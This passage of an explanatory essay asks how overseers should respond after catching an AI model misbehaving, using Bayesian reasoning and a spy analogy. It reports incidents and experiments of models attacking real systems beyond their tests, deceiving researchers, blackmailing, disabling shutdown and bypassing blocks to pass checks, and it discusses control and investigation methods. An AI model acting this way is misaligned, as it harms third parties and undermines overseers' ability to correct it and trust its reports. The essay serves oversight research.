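(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85,

or 85 per cent. If the disposition comes from the weights, that figure applies to every copy.

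Suppose an organisation has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being a spy, and the police arrest one. Before the arrest, the organisation should have expected one spy among its staff. Afterwards it should expect 0.999 among the remaining 999, so it has learned almost nothing about them. If spies recruit their friends, the arrest gives the organisation reason to suspect a few colleagues, but still not most of the staff.

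The 85 per cent depends heavily on how often a harmless model would do the same thing, and on what overseers believed beforehand.

| Chance that a harmless model would commit the act | Chance of a disposition to betray, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 83% |
| 1% | 85% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 5% |

What overseers can infer from one case also depends on how many tasks they searched. If a harmless model commits the act by accident once in a million tasks on average, a search of a million tasks has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Even if a disloyal model were certain to produce one, finding it would raise the probability that the model is disloyal only from 10 per cent to 15.

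After catching one instance, overseers can search their records for similar acts by others. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while taking security tests that a partner had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incident as serious as those four. No intelligence service has such a record of what its staff have done, though Anthropic was relying on one Claude model to check others.

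### Suspecting the whole workforce

Before the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, it moved him to a job supervising computer systems, where he no longer had access to sensitive information. In *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, Shlegeris said overseers of a model can't do the same, because suspecting one instance means suspecting all their AI "employees" at once, and they could hardly fire everybody. He wondered whether national security agencies had faced something similar on discovering that a large part of an organisation was compromised. Kelly couldn't say, but thought it would be a horrible situation.

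A service that moves one officer out of 1,000 loses about a thousandth of its work. Suspending a model can stop everything it does, and the more an organisation relies on the model, the stronger the temptation to explain the evidence away. Kelly's general advice on security failures is to assume that controls will fail at some point and to plan how to keep operating when they do. For a model, the plan might be to keep an older model or trained staff ready to take over the essential work.

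Overseers can also delay the suspension to learn more, as an intelligence service may watch a spy for a while before arresting him. In *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, an 80,000 Hours interview, Shlegeris suggests letting a model that has tried to escape think it has succeeded, and seeing what it does next. A service that tries this with a spy risks losing real secrets, whereas overseers could do it with a copy of the model in a sealed environment.

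### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice suspended part of its work after its models misbehaved. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason, early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company looked for "more evidence of alignment". Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so OpenAI had suspended only some uses of its models. Even so, OpenAI says raising its security standards brought "great cost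 and delays to frontier research".

The second pause, which lasted 11 days, began in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, cut off their internet access and had teams of models attack its restricted environments to find weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company credited the restart to security testing, repairs and better systems for monitoring and shutdown. Those measures make it harder for a model to get out, but they don't explain why the research model tried to get internet access.

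OpenAI came closer to removing a traitor when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had exceeded its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

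An intelligence service does not normally replace a traitor with a close relative who had the same upbringing, but a cancelled model's successor may share much of its training. Overseers should therefore extend some of their suspicion to the successor. How much depends on whether OpenAI removed the cause of the misconduct, and releasing the successor does not show that it did.

### A mistake, a high score or a betrayal?

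To choose a response, overseers need to know why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, requiring a user's approval for destructive actions may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will try to get around that rule too, and overseers will need more demanding precautions.

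The post lists ten alarming acts for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one blackmail experiment, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. In another, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority. If harmless models often do such things, the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth than the middle one.

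Researchers can test an explanation of a model's misbehaviour by checking what else it predicts. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was asked to make a small change to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked it from saving its work. In 13 per cent of runs it got around the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding effort, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. Another possibility was that it believed it was supposed to leave the errors alone. In that case it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about someone else in the same position, but it never did.

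The researchers then let Kimi choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model that knew it had done wrong might prefer a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, but Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. The researchers concluded that Kimi disliked effort and found no substantial evidence that it knew the user would object. But Kimi might also have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper that covers the same case, relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody has direct knowledge of a model's motive.

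A model can also break the rules deliberately for a reason much narrower than betrayal. In the July incident, many instances knowingly went outside their task to pass a test. The Alignment Forum post would count this as misalignment, since it reserves the word "mistake" for harm that a model causes without realising it, but the behaviour still isn't scheming. A model that cheats for a score is dangerous wherever cheating would raise its score, and fixing the scoring may help, whereas a scheming model might behave well under any scoring system until it had a chance to pursue its own goal.

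*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how far a model acts for reward by giving it contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. The task stays the same, as in a counterfactual rerun, so if the model's behavior changes to match the belief, reward is part of the reason for that behavior.

Innocent explanations can be wrong as well. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements alone. Reruns from different points in the transcripts had shown that the three models differed:

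- Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered it. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself on realising that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

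Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. It blames recklessness and a bias towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let the model continue. An investigator with only the original transcripts might have praised the research model for its restraint, when it had mostly been lucky.

### Does retraining remove the cause?

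Developers who catch a model misbehaving usually retrain it, which risks removing the behaviour they noticed but leaving its cause in place. In experiments, some models have behaved well in ordinary tests after corrective training but still misbehaved in particular situations.

However, there is some evidence that retraining can change more than the tested answers. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes models that became harmful as an unintended result of further training. When researchers retrained them to behave well, the models' descriptions of themselves changed along with their behaviour. But nothing suggests that these models were trying to hide anything, and a scheming model would describe itself as reformed whether or not it was.

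Overseers learn little about whether retraining worked by rerunning the scenario in which they caught the model, because a model that has reformed and a model that has only learned to behave well in that scenario will both pass. They therefore need to keep some scenarios out of the retraining and use them as tests. Suppose they think the two possibilities are equally likely, and that the second kind of model would misbehave in 10 per cent of new scenarios. The second kind of model would then have a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through 20 independent new scenarios without misbehaving. If the retrained model gets through all 20, the probability that it has reformed rises from 50 to 89 per cent. That figure is too high if the model can recognise the new scenarios as tests.

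In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, which may explain part of the improvement. It could not find a single root cause of the original behaviour, so it cannot be sure that it has removed the cause.

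### Would a catch persuade the people in charge?

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* gives the obvious answer, to stop using a model caught trying to escape, and acknowledges that this may seem absurdly little to ask of a developer. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that researchers can't count on even this and have to plan for developers who knowingly keep deploying a scheming model, although such a developer might at least spend far more on reducing the risk.

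Some of the resistance would be reasonable. The catch that raises a more worried colleague's suspicion to 85 per cent raises a manager's from 1 per cent to 34. If the manager also thinks harmless models do such things 10 per cent of the time, his suspicion rises only to 5 per cent. The Alignment Forum post adds that sensational stories about AI have made true alarms less credible, and that a competent scheming model would choose acts it could plausibly explain. More catches of the same kind may not help, because the same innocent explanation could account for them all. An experiment that distinguishes between the explanations would do more to change the manager's mind.

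The post nevertheless calls it strange to object that developers won't withdraw a model, because they have many less drastic options, such as monitoring the model more closely even if that slows work, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power. Even a company that cares only about speed has a reason to act, because a model that sabotages research would slow the company down.

OpenAI's conduct supports part of this reply. It paused training twice and held back a product without proof that any model was scheming. But the pauses were short, and the first followed an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI could not have kept quiet, because Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. A developer that caught a model privately, with no outside victim and a competitor close behind, would be under much less pressure to stop.

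### Who should look for the cause?

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the worst of them in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which models from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

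An investigation would first establish what happened, including whether the model deceived anyone, whether instances colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with that. METR says they would need to:

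- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to see how often similar incidents happened in training.

METR also suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour still appears. Nobody can repeat a spy's upbringing with parts left out. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

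Six days at OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues enough time to describe the July attack but not to find its origin, and METR says their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Anthropic has looked for a root cause without finding one, so this investigation will be a good test of whether outsiders with more access can find it.

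### The judgments that remain

When a service arrests a spy, it works out which secrets he passed on and whom they put in danger. Graves argues that an intelligence agency would have to do more if a model had misled it. The developer can patch the model, but it "cannot recall an intelligence estimate" or reopen a judgement that the agency has shared with an ally. The agency would have to find out what the affected reports said and which decisions relied on them.

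If a model helped to write 200 reports a week for six months, the agency could have about 5,200 to re-examine. At four hours each, this would take one analyst about ten years. The agency could have a different model redo the reports from the same sources and send analysts only those that differed materially from the originals. If 5 per cent did, the work would shrink to about six months. But this requires the agency to have kept the sources and the model's instructions, and the second model might share the first one's bias.

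Rewriting the reports would not undo their effect on the people who read them. Graves recalls that Israel had warnings before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, but its intelligence officers assumed Egypt would not go to war until it had achieved air superiority, so they gave the warnings too little weight. A model that chooses which reports analysts see and which to treat as noise could leave them with a similar assumption. They might keep using it in reports the model never touched, long after the agency had replaced the model.
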